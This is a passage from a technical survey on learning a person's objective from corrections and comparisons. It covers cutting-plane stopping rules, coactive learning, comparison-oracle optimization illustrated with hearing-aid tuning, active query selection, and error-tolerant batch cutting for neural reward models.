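Jin and colleagues interpret ε as indicating how far the guess is from the true weights. This is reasonable if the candidate set is roughly a cube. A cube of volume (2ε)ʳ has sides of length 2ε, so a guess at its centre is within ε of the truth on every weight.

But the set may be long and thin, like the rectangle in the first section. With two weights and ε = 0.1, the method stops when the area is at most 0.2² = 0.04. A strip 4 units long and 0.01 wide has that area. The guess at its centre is off by at most 0.005 across the strip's width but could be off by 2 along its length, which is 20 times ε.

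Such sets can arise if a person keeps correcting the same feature. Suppose four weights start between −5 and 5, and every correction halves the range of the first weight without affecting the others. After 23 corrections, the first weight is known to within about a millionth, and the volume is small enough for the method to stop. The other three weights could still be anywhere between −5 and 5.

Corrections that never reveal the scale have the same effect. In the version of the mug example with two unknown weights, every cut passes through the origin, so the candidate set narrows to a sliver along a line of constant ratio. Its area approaches zero and the method stops, but the sliver still extends from the origin to the edge of the starting box.

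So the theorem guarantees that the volume shrinks, but not that the guess approaches the true weights.

#### A better stopping rule

The robot could check the length of the candidate set without asking the person anything more. It has already computed the largest inscribed ellipsoid, and John's theorem says that the ellipsoid contains the whole candidate set if we enlarge it r times. The true weights therefore lie within

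r × (half the ellipsoid's longest axis)

of the guess. For the strip, half the longest axis is 2, so the bound is 4. That is twice the real maximum error, but it warns the designer that the guess may be far off. Stopping only when this bound falls below ε would guarantee the accuracy that the volume rule merely suggests. However, there would no longer be a limit on the number of corrections, because someone who keeps correcting the same feature may never shorten the longest axis.

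#### Cutting across the longest axis

A learner that chooses its own questions can avoid long, thin sets. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) developed a way to do this for market research, where companies use customers' choices between products to infer how much they value each feature. Their method adapts each question to the same person's earlier answers, whereas researchers had usually asked everyone the same questions or adapted them to other people's answers.

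With two products per question, it works as follows:

1. Find the centre and the longest axis of the candidate set.
2. Find the two points where that axis meets the edge of the set. Each point is a possible set of weights.
3. Offer two products, one suited to each of these sets of weights, so that the choice divides the candidates about equally, across the longest axis.

The cut shortens the set where uncertainty is greatest. If the customer chooses from four products instead of two, the answer gives three inequalities, because the chosen product must be better than each of the others.

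In simulations, the method did well when people's preferences differed widely and their answers contained few errors. The researchers also used it to help design executive education programmes. In that study, 354 people each chose online from sets of four options. Like other cutting-plane methods, this one has no protection against mistakes. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that one wrong answer can affect all the questions that follow.

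A robot that learns from corrections has less control, because the person decides what to correct. It could still influence the angle of the cut by changing the task, though Jin and colleagues didn't test this. For example, if the robot is unsure how much the person cares about the distance to a laptop, it could start on the other side of the laptop, so its path has to pass nearby.

### Corrections with a size

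Earlier methods used the size of a correction as well as its direction. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, studied people who push a robot arm while it moves. The robot takes its planned path and spreads the push smoothly along it to estimate the path the person wanted. It then changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features:

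new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. This formula is for weights on things the person likes. For a cost, the sign is reversed, so the weight on a feature goes up when the person pushes the robot towards less of it.

In the mug example, suppose w = 1, so the mug is at 5 cm, and α = 0.05. If the person pushes it down to 4 cm, z² falls from 25 to 16, and w rises by 0.05 × 9 to 1.45, close to the true weight of 1.5. If the person instead pushes it to 2 cm, w rises to 2.05, and next time the robot will carry the mug at 3.3 cm, which is too low.

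As the first section noted, such mistakes are easier to make near the desired motion. "Lower" is the correct direction whether the mug is at 5 cm or 4.2 cm. At 5 cm, any downward push of less than 2 cm improves its position, but at 4.2 cm, a push of more than 0.4 cm makes it worse.

Bajcsy and colleagues asked ten people to correct a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. One version of the robot learned from each push, and the other returned to its original path as soon as the person let go. People pushed the learning robot for less time and with less total effort, and it performed the tasks better. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well it understood them at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other version. But they didn't find its reactions any easier to predict.

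The study is good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes instead of ignoring them. It doesn't show that the size of a push is useful, since neither version used direction alone. The researchers also chose the goal, showed it to the participants, and told the robot which two features might matter.

#### Returning something slightly better

Coactive learning also relies on improvements of a definite size. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a system that presents something, such as a list of search results, to a user who returns a slightly better version, though not necessarily the best possible one. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks only on B and D, the system can infer that B, D, A, C would have been a better order.

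The learner starts with all its weights at zero. In each round it presents whatever scores highest under its current weights, receives the improved version, and adds the difference in features to the weights. This is almost the same rule as for the robot arm, but Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove how well it performs. Suppose each improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between what the system presented and the best it could have presented. After T rounds, the average gap is at most

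2 × F × |w*| / (α√T),

where F is the largest possible size of a feature list and |w*| is the overall size of the true weights.

The proof relies on a limit to how fast the learner's weights can grow. The learner always presents the option that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's version never scores higher, and the length of the weight vector after T rounds is at most 2F√T. Each improvement increases the inner product of the learner's weights with the true weights w* by exactly the value gained, so the total gain is at most 2F√T × |w*|. Dividing by T, and by α to allow for partial improvements, gives the bound.

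If F and |w*| are both 1 and each improvement closes half the gap, the average gap is at most 0.2 after 400 rounds and 0.1 after 1,600. Halving the bound always takes four times as many rounds. The researchers prove that no learner can do fundamentally better in general. By contrast, halving ε in the pendulum example adds only about ten corrections to K.

These two guarantees cover different things. The coactive bound covers only the value of what the system presents, so the learned weights could be quite different from the true ones and still lead to good results. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound, which is an advantage when there are thousands of them. Mistakes also do limited harm, because a version that is worse than the original adds to the bound but doesn't permanently rule anything out.

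Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether clicks indicate improvements, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They moved the pages each student had clicked to the top of the results list and compared the new list with the original, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the student had clicked nothing or only the first result, so the list didn't change.

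### Tests of direction against size

Jin and colleagues first compared their cutting-plane method with the earlier update rule on the simulated pendulum, using corrections of three fixed sizes. With the largest corrections, the earlier rule learned quickly but became unstable after about 30 corrections, because its steps were too big for the small errors that remained. With the smallest, it was stable but slow. In two of the three tests it settled on the wrong weights, though the pendulum still moved correctly. The cutting-plane method found the true weights every time and needed fewer corrections.

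They then recruited 17 volunteers, none of whom had played the games before. In one game, participants used a keyboard to teach a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, they taught a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, to fly through a gate and land. The learner had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each participant played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which one was in use. A round failed if the robot hadn't succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

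In the direction-only method, the robot recorded which keys the person pressed and when. In the other method, it also treated a longer press as a larger correction.

| Outcome | Direction only | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% |
| Robot arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Robot arm: early rounds failed | 0 | 0.82 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
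| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |
| Quadrotor: early rounds failed | 0 | 0.24 |

The early failures are the rounds that participants lost before they began to succeed consistently. All the differences were statistically significant except the last. Ten of the 17 participants said the robot seemed much smarter with the direction-only method.

The number of corrections fell by more than two-thirds in both games. But the methods differed in their update rules as well as their feedback. The direction-only method cut the candidate set, while the earlier method moved the weights by a step that depended on the size of the correction. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from leaving out the size and how much came from the better update rule. The pendulum tests suggest that the rule accounts for part of it, because the earlier rule was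 slower even when its corrections were small enough to be valid.

Researchers could separate the two explanations fairly easily by letting people make corrections with a size and having the cutting-plane method use only the direction. This is possible because every key press has a direction, whether or not the robot also records its length. If the method performed as well with these corrections as with direction-only ones, the update rule would explain most of the difference. If it performed worse, having to judge the size of a correction might itself make people worse at choosing its direction.

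The researchers also tried the direction-only method on a real quadrotor, with one person who had practised on the simulated version. The first flight missed the gate on one side and the second was too low. The third came too close to the frame, which triggered an emergency stop, but the person had already made a correction that the robot could use. The fourth flight succeeded.

Three or four corrections are far too few to determine five weights for the arm or seven for the quadrotor. If each correction halves the candidate set, four of them leave a sixteenth of its original volume. Participants corrected the robots in different ways and still succeeded, so many different sets of weights must have been good enough. The games tested whether the robot could complete one course, and many objectives that produce the same path on that course would produce different paths if someone moved the gate.

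## Finding the best option from comparisons alone

Finding the best option doesn't require learning the whole objective. An audiologist fitting a hearing aid, for example, only needs to know which setting suits the listener best. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives hearing aids and prescription lenses as examples of tuning by asking "better or worse?"

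The methods in the previous section assumed that the objective was a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The methods in this section make assumptions only about the objective's overall shape, so they cover many more objectives but usually need many more answers.

Suppose a hearing aid has two dials, and the listener's cost is

cost = (bass − 2)² + 4 × (treble − 3)².

The best setting is 2 for bass and 3 for treble. The listener doesn't know the formula and can only say which of two settings sounds better.

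### Two kinds of question

Theorists call a source of answers an oracle. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021) define two relevant oracles in *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*. A comparison oracle takes two points and returns the one with the lower cost. A directional-preference oracle takes a point and a direction, and returns whether a tiny step that way would raise or lower the cost. The second resembles a directional correction, except that the learner proposes the direction and the person only says whether it would help.

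Comparing two nearby points gives almost the same information as asking about a direction. The two answers agree if the points are close enough, but they can differ if the points are further apart, because a long step can overshoot, as a hard push did with the mug.

### From comparisons to a direction

With bass at 6 and treble at 5, the cost rises at a rate of 8 per unit of bass and 16 per unit of treble. Together these rates form the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Zhang and Li showed in 2024 how to find this direction in three stages:

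1. Raise each dial slightly and ask whether the sound gets better or worse. Here both changes make it worse, so both rates are positive.
2. Find the dial with the highest rate. If the learner raises the bass slightly and lowers the treble by the same amount, the sound improves, so treble has the higher rate.
3. Find the ratio between the rates. If the learner raises the bass by one small step and lowers the treble by b steps, the listener is indifferent when 8 = 16b. Binary search finds b = 0.5.

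The steepest increase is therefore one part bass to two parts treble, and the steepest improvement is the opposite. With d dials, the version of this method in Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, takes

2d − 1 + (d − 1) × log₂(8√d / error)

comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up. The error is the distance between the tips of the estimated and true directions, drawn as arrows of length 1. An error of 0.05, or about three degrees, takes 23 comparisons with three dials and 1,288 with a hundred. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, prove that no method can guarantee this accuracy for a hundred dials with fewer than 264.

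Comparisons can reveal the gradient's direction, but no number of them can reveal its size, because doubling the objective everywhere would leave all the answers the same.

Karabag and colleagues had earlier used a slower method that tracks a cone of possible directions. In each round, the learner asks about d perpendicular directions, and the answers confine the gradient to one sector of the cone. The learner then draws a narrower cone around that sector. With a hundred dials, a round of 100 questions may reduce the sine of the cone's angle by only 0.5%. Their full method for finding the best point needs on the order of d⁴ comparisons. It was still an advance, because older comparison methods had no similar guarantee. One of them, the widely used Nelder–Mead method from 1965, can stop at a point that isn't the best even when the objective is well behaved.

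### From directions to the best point

Richtárik and Mahran make three assumptions:

- The cost is convex. If we blend two settings, the cost of the blend is never higher than the same blend of their costs, so there is no second valley in which to get stuck.
- The cost is smooth. The gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance.
- The starting point is within a distance R of a best point.

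The aim is a point whose cost is within ε of the lowest possible. They measure the required accuracy by

A = LR²/ε.

Under these assumptions, the objective's value at the starting point is at most LR²/2 above the minimum. An accuracy of A = 2,500 therefore means reducing this largest possible gap by a factor of 1,250.

The simplest approach, normalised descent, repeatedly estimates the direction of steepest improvement and takes a step of fixed length. It needs on the order of dA comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting-plane methods, which use each estimated direction to cut away part of the search region, need on the order of d². Zhang and Li proved both bounds. They also asked whether comparisons could support accelerated methods, which reach a given accuracy in far fewer steps when the full gradient is available.

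#### A search along a line and over a plane

Richtárik and Mahran showed in November 2026 that they can. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the direction of steepest increase as an arrow of length 1, and add it to the sum of all earlier arrows.
2. Move the opposite way for as long as the cost keeps falling.
3. Take the plane that passes through the original starting point and the point just found, and runs parallel to the sum of the arrows. Find the best point on it, and start the next round there.

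In the hearing-aid example, the first line search goes from bass 6 and treble 5 to about bass 4.8 and treble 2.6, which reduces the objective from 32 to 8.5. The plane in the second round contains every possible setting because there are only two dials, so searching it would find the best one. With a hundred dials, a plane contains only a small fraction of the possible settings, and the method needs many rounds.

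The plane search makes the method fast because of the angles it produces. At the best point on a plane, no move within the plane lowers the cost, so the gradient is at right angles to the plane. Each new arrow is therefore at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of K arrows then has a length of only √K. Combining this with convexity gives

sum over all rounds of (excess cost / slope) ≤ R√K,

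where the slope is the size of the gradient. This limits how often the slope can be gentle while the excess cost is still high. When the slope is steep, the line search makes rapid progress, lowering the cost by at least slope²/(2L). Together, these facts imply that the excess cost after K rounds is at most

2LR²/K².

Reaching the target therefore takes √(2A) rounds, which is 71 when A = 2,500.

#### Why the size of the gradient isn't needed

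Accelerated methods usually take longer steps where the slope is steeper, so they require its size. The new method gives every arrow length 1 and uses a line search to determine how far to move. The slope's size is used only in the proof. Replacing the objective with its square root would therefore change all the slopes but none of the moves, because every comparison between points would have the same result.

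Another standard technique makes the problem faster to solve by adding a small, known penalty for moving away from the starting point. Comparisons don't allow this either, because they show which setting is better but not whether it is better by enough to outweigh the penalty.

The bound of 71 rounds assumes exact directions and searches, which a finite number of comparisons can't provide. Richtárik and Mahran prove that small errors do little harm if the method runs for 10√A rounds, or 500 here.

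### How many comparisons it takes

The table shows how the number of answers grows, with figures for d = 100 and A = 2,500. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised descent, comparisons | dA | 250,000 |
| Cutting planes, comparisons | d² | 10,000 |
| Richtárik and Mahran, comparisons | d√A | 5,000 |
| Best method with exact costs | d√A | 5,000 |

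The last two rows match. An exact objective value contains far more information than the answer to a comparison, but it is hardly more useful for this purpose. Estimating a gradient takes about d + 1 exact values, because each covers only one point, and using comparisons instead takes only a logarithmic factor more queries.

For A between 32 and d², every comparison method needs at least on the order of d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dorn and colleagues proved in 2026 that methods using exact costs need on the order of d√A of them in this range. The bound also applies to comparisons because two exact costs determine the result of a comparison, so a method that needs T comparisons could run on 2T exact costs. When A is above d², cutting planes are close to optimal.

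The constants matter a great deal, though. By Richtárik and Mahran's explicit formulas, their method needs at most about 73 million comparisons in this example, while cutting planes need at most about 3.4 million. About 98% of the 73 million go to searching planes, which the method has to do with extreme precision. With 1,000 dials and the same A, the new method has the lower limit, at about 85 million comparisons against 350 million for cutting planes. The theorem describes how the number of comparisons grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't make the new method the better choice for a hundred dials. The lower bound is also loose, since its explicit formula gives less than one comparison for this example.

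#### Costs with sharp corners

Smoothness is essential to the d√A result. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) studies convex objectives that can have sharp corners but can't rise faster than a fixed rate. To get within about 1/√d of the minimum, in suitable units, a deterministic method needs at least on the order of d²/log d exact values of such an objective. Before July 2026, the best lower bound was on the order of d, while a method from 1996 needed about d² values, ignoring logarithmic factors. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof that closed this gap, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

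The proof uses cost functions built from d/2 linear pieces, where the cost at any point is the height of the highest piece there. Each piece has d/2 unknown slopes, so d = 100 gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 unknown slopes in total. The exact cost at a point gives the height of only the highest piece, which fixes at most about one of these slopes, so a learner has to ask about many points before it can locate the minimum. The bound also applies to comparisons, because a learner that knows the exact costs at two points can compare them.

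A learner that receives the gradient as well as the objective's value needs only on the order of d answers. A person who could state the direction and size of the steepest improvement would therefore greatly reduce the number of answers the learner needs, but a directional correction gives much less information than this.

### When answers are noisy

Jamieson and colleagues allow for mistakes. They assume that the chance of a correct comparison is at least

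½ + min(δ₀, μ × gap^(κ−1)),

where the gap is the difference in cost and δ₀, μ and κ describe the person's reliability. If κ = 1, the person is equally reliable however close the options are. If κ = 2, reliability falls towards a coin toss in proportion to the gap. The Thurstone model from the section on ratings is an example.

For κ = 2, they prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, whether the person gives comparisons or noisy costs, so a tenfold smaller error takes about a hundred times as many answers. This is because a person judges options near the best one almost at random, and a learner with noisy costs has similar trouble telling them apart. With noisy gradients, a tenfold smaller error takes only about ten times as many answers.

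"The same rate" describes how the error shrinks with the number of answers, T, but not how it grows with the number of dials, d. No method using noisy costs can guarantee an error below the order of √(d/T), while the guarantee for their comparison method is on the order of d√(d/T). With a hundred dials, the second is a hundred times larger, and closing that gap would take 10,000 times as many answers. The result also requires the cost to curve upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere, so it can't have flat regions.

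Richtárik and Mahran's method tolerates wrong answers if each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, because the learner can repeat every question and take the majority answer. This condition corresponds to κ = 1. Their guarantee doesn't apply under the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of a right answer approaches one half as the gap between the two options closes.

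### When there is no underlying function

Scheinberg and Xiong object that a person's preferences may not come from any particular cost function. They give three functions of the distance x from the best point:

- x itself
- log(1 + x)
- log(1 + x) up to a distance of 1, and x beyond it

The first is convex, the second isn't, and the third jumps from 0.69 to 1. All three produce the same comparisons, because the closer point is always better. A guarantee that the value will be within ε of the minimum therefore depends on which function the researcher chooses.

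They solve this by making assumptions about the preferences themselves. The person must be able to compare any two points, with ties allowed, and the answers must never form a loop. Preferences are convex if, whenever two options are both at least as good as a third, any blend of the two is also at least as good as the third. All three functions above give convex preferences, even though only one of the functions is convex.

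They also measure success without using a cost function. Their level-set optimality gap is the distance from the best point to the nearest option that the person considers exactly as good as the current one. In the hearing-aid example, the setting with bass 6 and treble 5 is 4.5 units from the best one. But the nearest setting that the listener likes exactly as much, with bass 2 and treble 5.8, is 2.8 units from the best one, so the gap is 2.8.

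Their main method is a form of normalised descent. Starting at a distance of D, it needs on the order of d × D²/ε² comparisons to reduce the gap to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 dials and a gap of one tenth of the starting distance, their explicit bound is about 1.6 million comparisons. The bound holds only if the sets of equally good options don't become too sharply curved near the best point, which is true for many common objectives, including the listener's.

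The learner also has to decide how far apart the options in each comparison should be. Richtárik and Mahran calculate this distance from L, R and ε, which the learner has to know in advance. Scheinberg and Xiong's adaptive version tries steps of equal length in opposite directions from the current point. If both lead to worse points, the steps are too long to show which way is downhill, so the learner halves them and tries again. With many dials, the adaptive version needs roughly twice as many comparisons to estimate a direction.

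### Choosing among combinations

In many choices, each option is a combination of separate items, such as the sections in a report or the roads in a route. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) assume that each of n items has an unknown weight and that the best combination is the permitted one with the lowest total weight. The learner can compare only permitted combinations, so it can't compare single items unless each is a complete option by itself.

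A hundred items can form about 10³⁰ combinations, but with n items the learner can always find the best permitted combination using on the order of n² comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. So few are needed because one answer can imply others. If someone prefers a report with sections A and C to one with B and C, A must be better than B. They must then also prefer A and D to B and D, so the learner doesn't need to ask. The proof adapts the inference dimension, a measure of how soon such deductions become possible, from the section on approvals.

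Working out the deductions can take a computer exponentially long, but Cohen-Addad and colleagues give fast methods for several standard problems. One is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns without any loops. When two such networks differ in only one cable, comparing them shows which of the two cables is cheaper. The learner uses these comparisons to order the cables by cost, then adds them starting with the cheapest, skipping any that would form a loop. With n possible cables, this takes on the order of n log n comparisons. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also give fast methods for finding shortest routes, pairing up two groups at the lowest total cost, and splitting a network by cutting as few links as possible.

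If the weights are whole numbers between −B and B, on the order of nB log(nB) comparisons are enough to rank every combination. Ties are especially useful because the difference between two tied combinations gives a linear equation for the weights, and a few such equations can show that many other combinations are also tied.

The assumption that weights add up is strong. Two sections of a report may repeat each other, so having both is worth little more than having one. A section may also make no sense without another. In either case, the deduction about sections A and B could be wrong.

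### What people can't do

These results are theorems, and the papers report no experiments with people. Several of their assumptions are unrealistic for human judges.

Preferences are often not convex, so a method that follows local improvements can stop at one good kind of report and miss a better one. Directional corrections can fail in the same way.

The methods for dials also assume that the learner can ask about any point. In the example with A = 2,500, Richtárik and Mahran's method searches as far as 9,500 × R from the starting point, which is more than 42,000 units if the hearing aid starts 4.5 units from its best setting. Text raises a different problem, because nobody can write a draft that is 0.01 points more accurate than another and otherwise identical. The results on combinations are more realistic in this respect, since they only require people to compare complete, permitted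 options.

The most serious difficulty is that people can't distinguish options that are nearly the same. For A = 100, the plane search has to find the minimum to within about 5 × 10⁻²³ × LR², which Richtárik and Mahran warn may be too fine even for ordinary computer arithmetic. Estimating a direction requires less precision but is still hard. If the objective is the squared distance from the best point, and the learner wants a direction with an error of at most 0.1 for a hundred dials, Scheinberg and Xiong's guarantee requires comparing settings whose objective values differ by at most about 0.25%. Most of the differences are much smaller, because the method looks for directions in which the objective hardly changes. Longer steps would make the differences easier to judge, but the curvature of the objective would make the estimated direction less accurate.

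The assumption that preferences are consistent also fails when differences are too small to notice. A listener may hear no difference between treble levels of 3.0 and 3.2, or between 3.2 and 3.4, but still prefer 3.0 to 3.4. Under Scheinberg and Xiong's assumptions, if the first two pairs are tied, the third must be too.

Finally, the methods require many comparisons even when there are few dials. With three dials and A = 100, the explicit bound for cutting planes is 1,092 comparisons, which would take about three hours at ten seconds each. A real fitting can probably stop much sooner, because the listener only needs a setting they can't tell apart from the best one.

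## Choosing which questions to ask and coping with wrong answers

The simplest way to collect comparisons is to pair outcomes at random. Almost any pair helps at first, but as the candidate set shrinks, the remaining candidates rank more and more pairs the same way, and asking about those pairs rules nothing out.

Suppose a learner is trying to find an unknown number between 0 and 1, and each question asks whether the number is above some threshold. If the learner picks n thresholds at random, the answers confine the number to an interval with an average length of 2/(n + 2). After 98 questions, the average length is 0.02, so a new random threshold has a 98% chance of falling outside the interval, where the learner already knows the answer. Binary search halves the interval with each question, so it reaches a shorter interval in six questions.

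### Three rules for choosing a question

Choosing questions by what they are likely to reveal is called active learning. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several families of rules, including asking where one model is least certain and asking where a committee of models disagrees. Three rules are common for comparisons:

- Volume removal picks the question whose less helpful answer would still remove the most candidates. If people make mistakes, an answer removes candidates only in part. For example, a candidate that gave the answer a 70% chance loses 30% of its weight.
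- Information gain picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the objective. It is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that would remain even if the learner knew the objective.
- Disagreement picks the question that divides the candidates most evenly over which option is better, however slight their preferences. The score is 4 × (share preferring the first) × (share preferring the second), which is 1 for an even split.

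These rules can lead to different questions. Suppose four candidates are equally likely, and each predicts how often the reader would choose the first of two drafts.

| Pair of drafts | Predictions | Volume removal | Information gain | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Slightly different | 55%, 55%, 49%, 49% | 0.48 | 0.003 bits | 1 |
| Very different | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.28 | 0.56 bits | 0.75 |

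Volume removal picks the first pair because either answer halves the weight of all four candidates, but this leaves their relative weights unchanged, so the learner learns nothing. Disagreement picks the second pair, although the two sides make nearly the same prediction. Information gain picks the third, the only pair from which the learner would learn much. If the reader never made mistakes, all three rules would favor an even split.

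#### Questions that are too hard

Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Liu and colleagues explain, estimating the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. If only one weight is unknown, the information in an answer is proportional to

(difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the chance of choosing the better option. A larger difference helps until the answer becomes too predictable. The best question is one that the person answers correctly about 92% of the time, so it should be fairly easy.

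Easy questions become rarer as learning goes on. Once all the candidates are close to the true objective, they differ only in how they rank pairs whose true values are almost equal, and people judge such pairs least reliably. The formula also assumes, as the model does, that only the gap in value affects errors, but two long reports can be hard to compare even if one is much better.

A learner can also aim its questions at gaps in its knowledge. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot first learns from demonstrations, then works out which features the demonstrations left unclear and asks for comparisons involving those features.

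### Cutting with neural networks

The cutting methods in earlier sections relied on the objective being a weighted sum, so that each answer cut the candidate set along a plane. In a neural reward model, an answer cuts the space of possible networks along a complicated curved surface, and finding the centre of what remains is impractical. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, work with a small sample of candidates instead. Their method repeats four steps:

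1. Find 16 neural networks that fit the answers so far.
2. Plan a robot's movements using the average of their rewards, and divide the recordings into short clips.
3. Pick pairs of clips at random, but ask about a pair only if its disagreement score is above 0.75. With 16 networks, at least five must prefer each clip.
4. After ten answers, give each possible network one vote for every answer it predicts correctly. The networks with all ten votes form the new candidate set.

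To adjust the networks, Xie and colleagues replace the number of votes with a smooth approximation, as the rating method R4 does with ranks, and start from 16 different points. They then check the real votes and replace any network that fails with a slightly altered copy of one that passed.

#### What the guarantee depends on

Xie and colleagues prove that if every answer is right, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned reward model mispredicts at most a share ε of comparisons after on the order of

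ζ × (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) × log(1/ε)

answers. Two quantities in this bound describe how hard the problem is.

The first, d, is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the reward model is. It is the largest number of comparisons for which the model can fit every possible pattern of answers. A weighted sum of three features, with positive or negative weights, has a VC dimension of 3. It can fit all eight patterns of answers to three suitably chosen comparisons, but it cannot fit all sixteen patterns for any set of four.

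The second, ζ, is the disagreement coefficient. Among the candidates that differ from the true objective on at most a share ρ of comparisons, call a comparison disputed if any two of them disagree on it. ζ is the largest possible ratio of the disputed share to ρ. In the example with one unknown number, candidates within ρ of the truth disagree only about thresholds within ρ on either side of it, so ζ is 2. At the other extreme, suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and, for each one, a candidate that is wrong only about that comparison. Each of these candidates is wrong on a share of only 1/1,000, but all 1,000 comparisons are disputed, so ζ is 1,000. Choosing questions carefully hardly helps here, because each answer eliminates only one wrong candidate.

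The proof uses batches large enough that the surviving candidates are wrong about at most 1/(2ζ) of the disputed comparisons. By the definition of ζ, each batch then at least halves the share of comparisons in dispute, so the number of batches grows only with log(1/ε). The usual bound for random questions grows with 1/ε, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many answers.

The theorem describes an idealised version of the method in which batches grow with ζ and d, whereas batches in the experiments contained ten answers. The networks had more than 130,000 weights, and the VC dimension of such networks generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. The experiments used only 300 to 1,500 answers, so the bound doesn't explain why so few were enough.

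### One wrong answer

Under a strict cut, a single false answer permanently removes the true objective, as a wrong directional correction did. Xie and colleagues prove this in Lemma 5.1. Someone who answers each question correctly 90% of the time gets all ten answers in a batch right only 35% of the time.

Sometimes the mistake becomes obvious. Suppose the reader, whose true weights are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, accidentally agrees to give up a point of accuracy for a point of brevity. The learner concludes that b > a. If the reader later refuses to give up a point of accuracy for two points of brevity, then a > 2b, and no positive weights fit both answers. But a neural network can fit many answers that seem to contradict each other, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

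Xie and colleagues handle wrong answers with a conservative cut. The designer chooses γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that could be wrong, and keeps every candidate objective that agrees with at least a fraction 1 − γ of the answers. With γ = 20% and ten answers per batch, a candidate must agree with at least eight. The true objective is kept as long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers, and the learner never has to identify which ones they are.

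Each batch removes fewer candidates when some errors are allowed. A candidate that predicts answers no better than a coin toss survives about 0.1% of the time if no errors are allowed, 5.5% if two are, and 17% if three are.

*RoDiF* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's actions by gradually refining random noise.

#### Tests with wrong answers

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions and reversed a random selection of answers in each batch. The rival method, based on an earlier system, PEBBLE, trained three networks on all the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows each method's average score over five runs, as a percentage of the score from planning with the true reward.

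| Wrong answers | Swinging up a pole: batch cutting | Rival | Walking: batch cutting | Rival | Standing up: batch cutting | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 94% | 64% | 51% |
| 10% | 92% | 68% | 93% | 89% | 70% | 41% |
| 20% | 88% | 35% | 95% | 85% | 56% | 40% |
| 30% | 75% | 29% | 88% | 59% | 51% | 33% |

Without errors, the methods performed similarly on two of the three tasks. With 30% errors, batch cutting did much better than the rival on the first two. The third task, in which a four-legged robot had to stand on its hind legs, was harder. With 20% errors, batch cutting scored −76 and the rival −101, compared with −31 for the true reward. These results varied a lot between runs.

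The penalty for contradicting an answer may explain part of the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, the penalty grows with the gap in value the model predicts, so a wrong answer about an obvious case can change the model a lot. In batch cutting, a wrong answer counts as only one vote, whatever the gap. But the rival method also used only three networks instead of 16, and Xie and colleagues didn't test any other method designed to resist errors.

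They also set γ to the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. On the walking task with 20% errors, setting γ to 0 made the results much worse, while setting it to 30% made little difference. So overestimating γ is safer than underestimating it.

Real errors are also unevenly spread. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches of ten contain more than two errors, and any of those batches can remove the true objective. The error rate varies less in larger batches. With 100 answers and an allowance of 30 errors, only about 0.6% of batches exceed the limit. The designer should estimate the error rate from questions the learner would choose, because people will probably make more mistakes on those than on random pairs.

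### Asking the same question again

A learner can also repeat each question and take the majority answer. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − δ after

ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²)

repeats. For 99% confidence, this is 58 repeats if p is 70% and about 23,000 if p is 51%. The formula is cautious, and a little over 30 and about 13,500 repeats would really be enough. In either case, halving the person's advantage over a coin toss quadruples the cost.

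Each question in a sequence needs more repeats than a single question would, because the majority answer to every question has to be right. Finding the reader's three weights to within a hundredth of their range took at least 20 error-free answers. If p is 70% for every answer, being 99% confident that all 20 majority answers are right takes 96 repeats of each question, or 1,920 answers.

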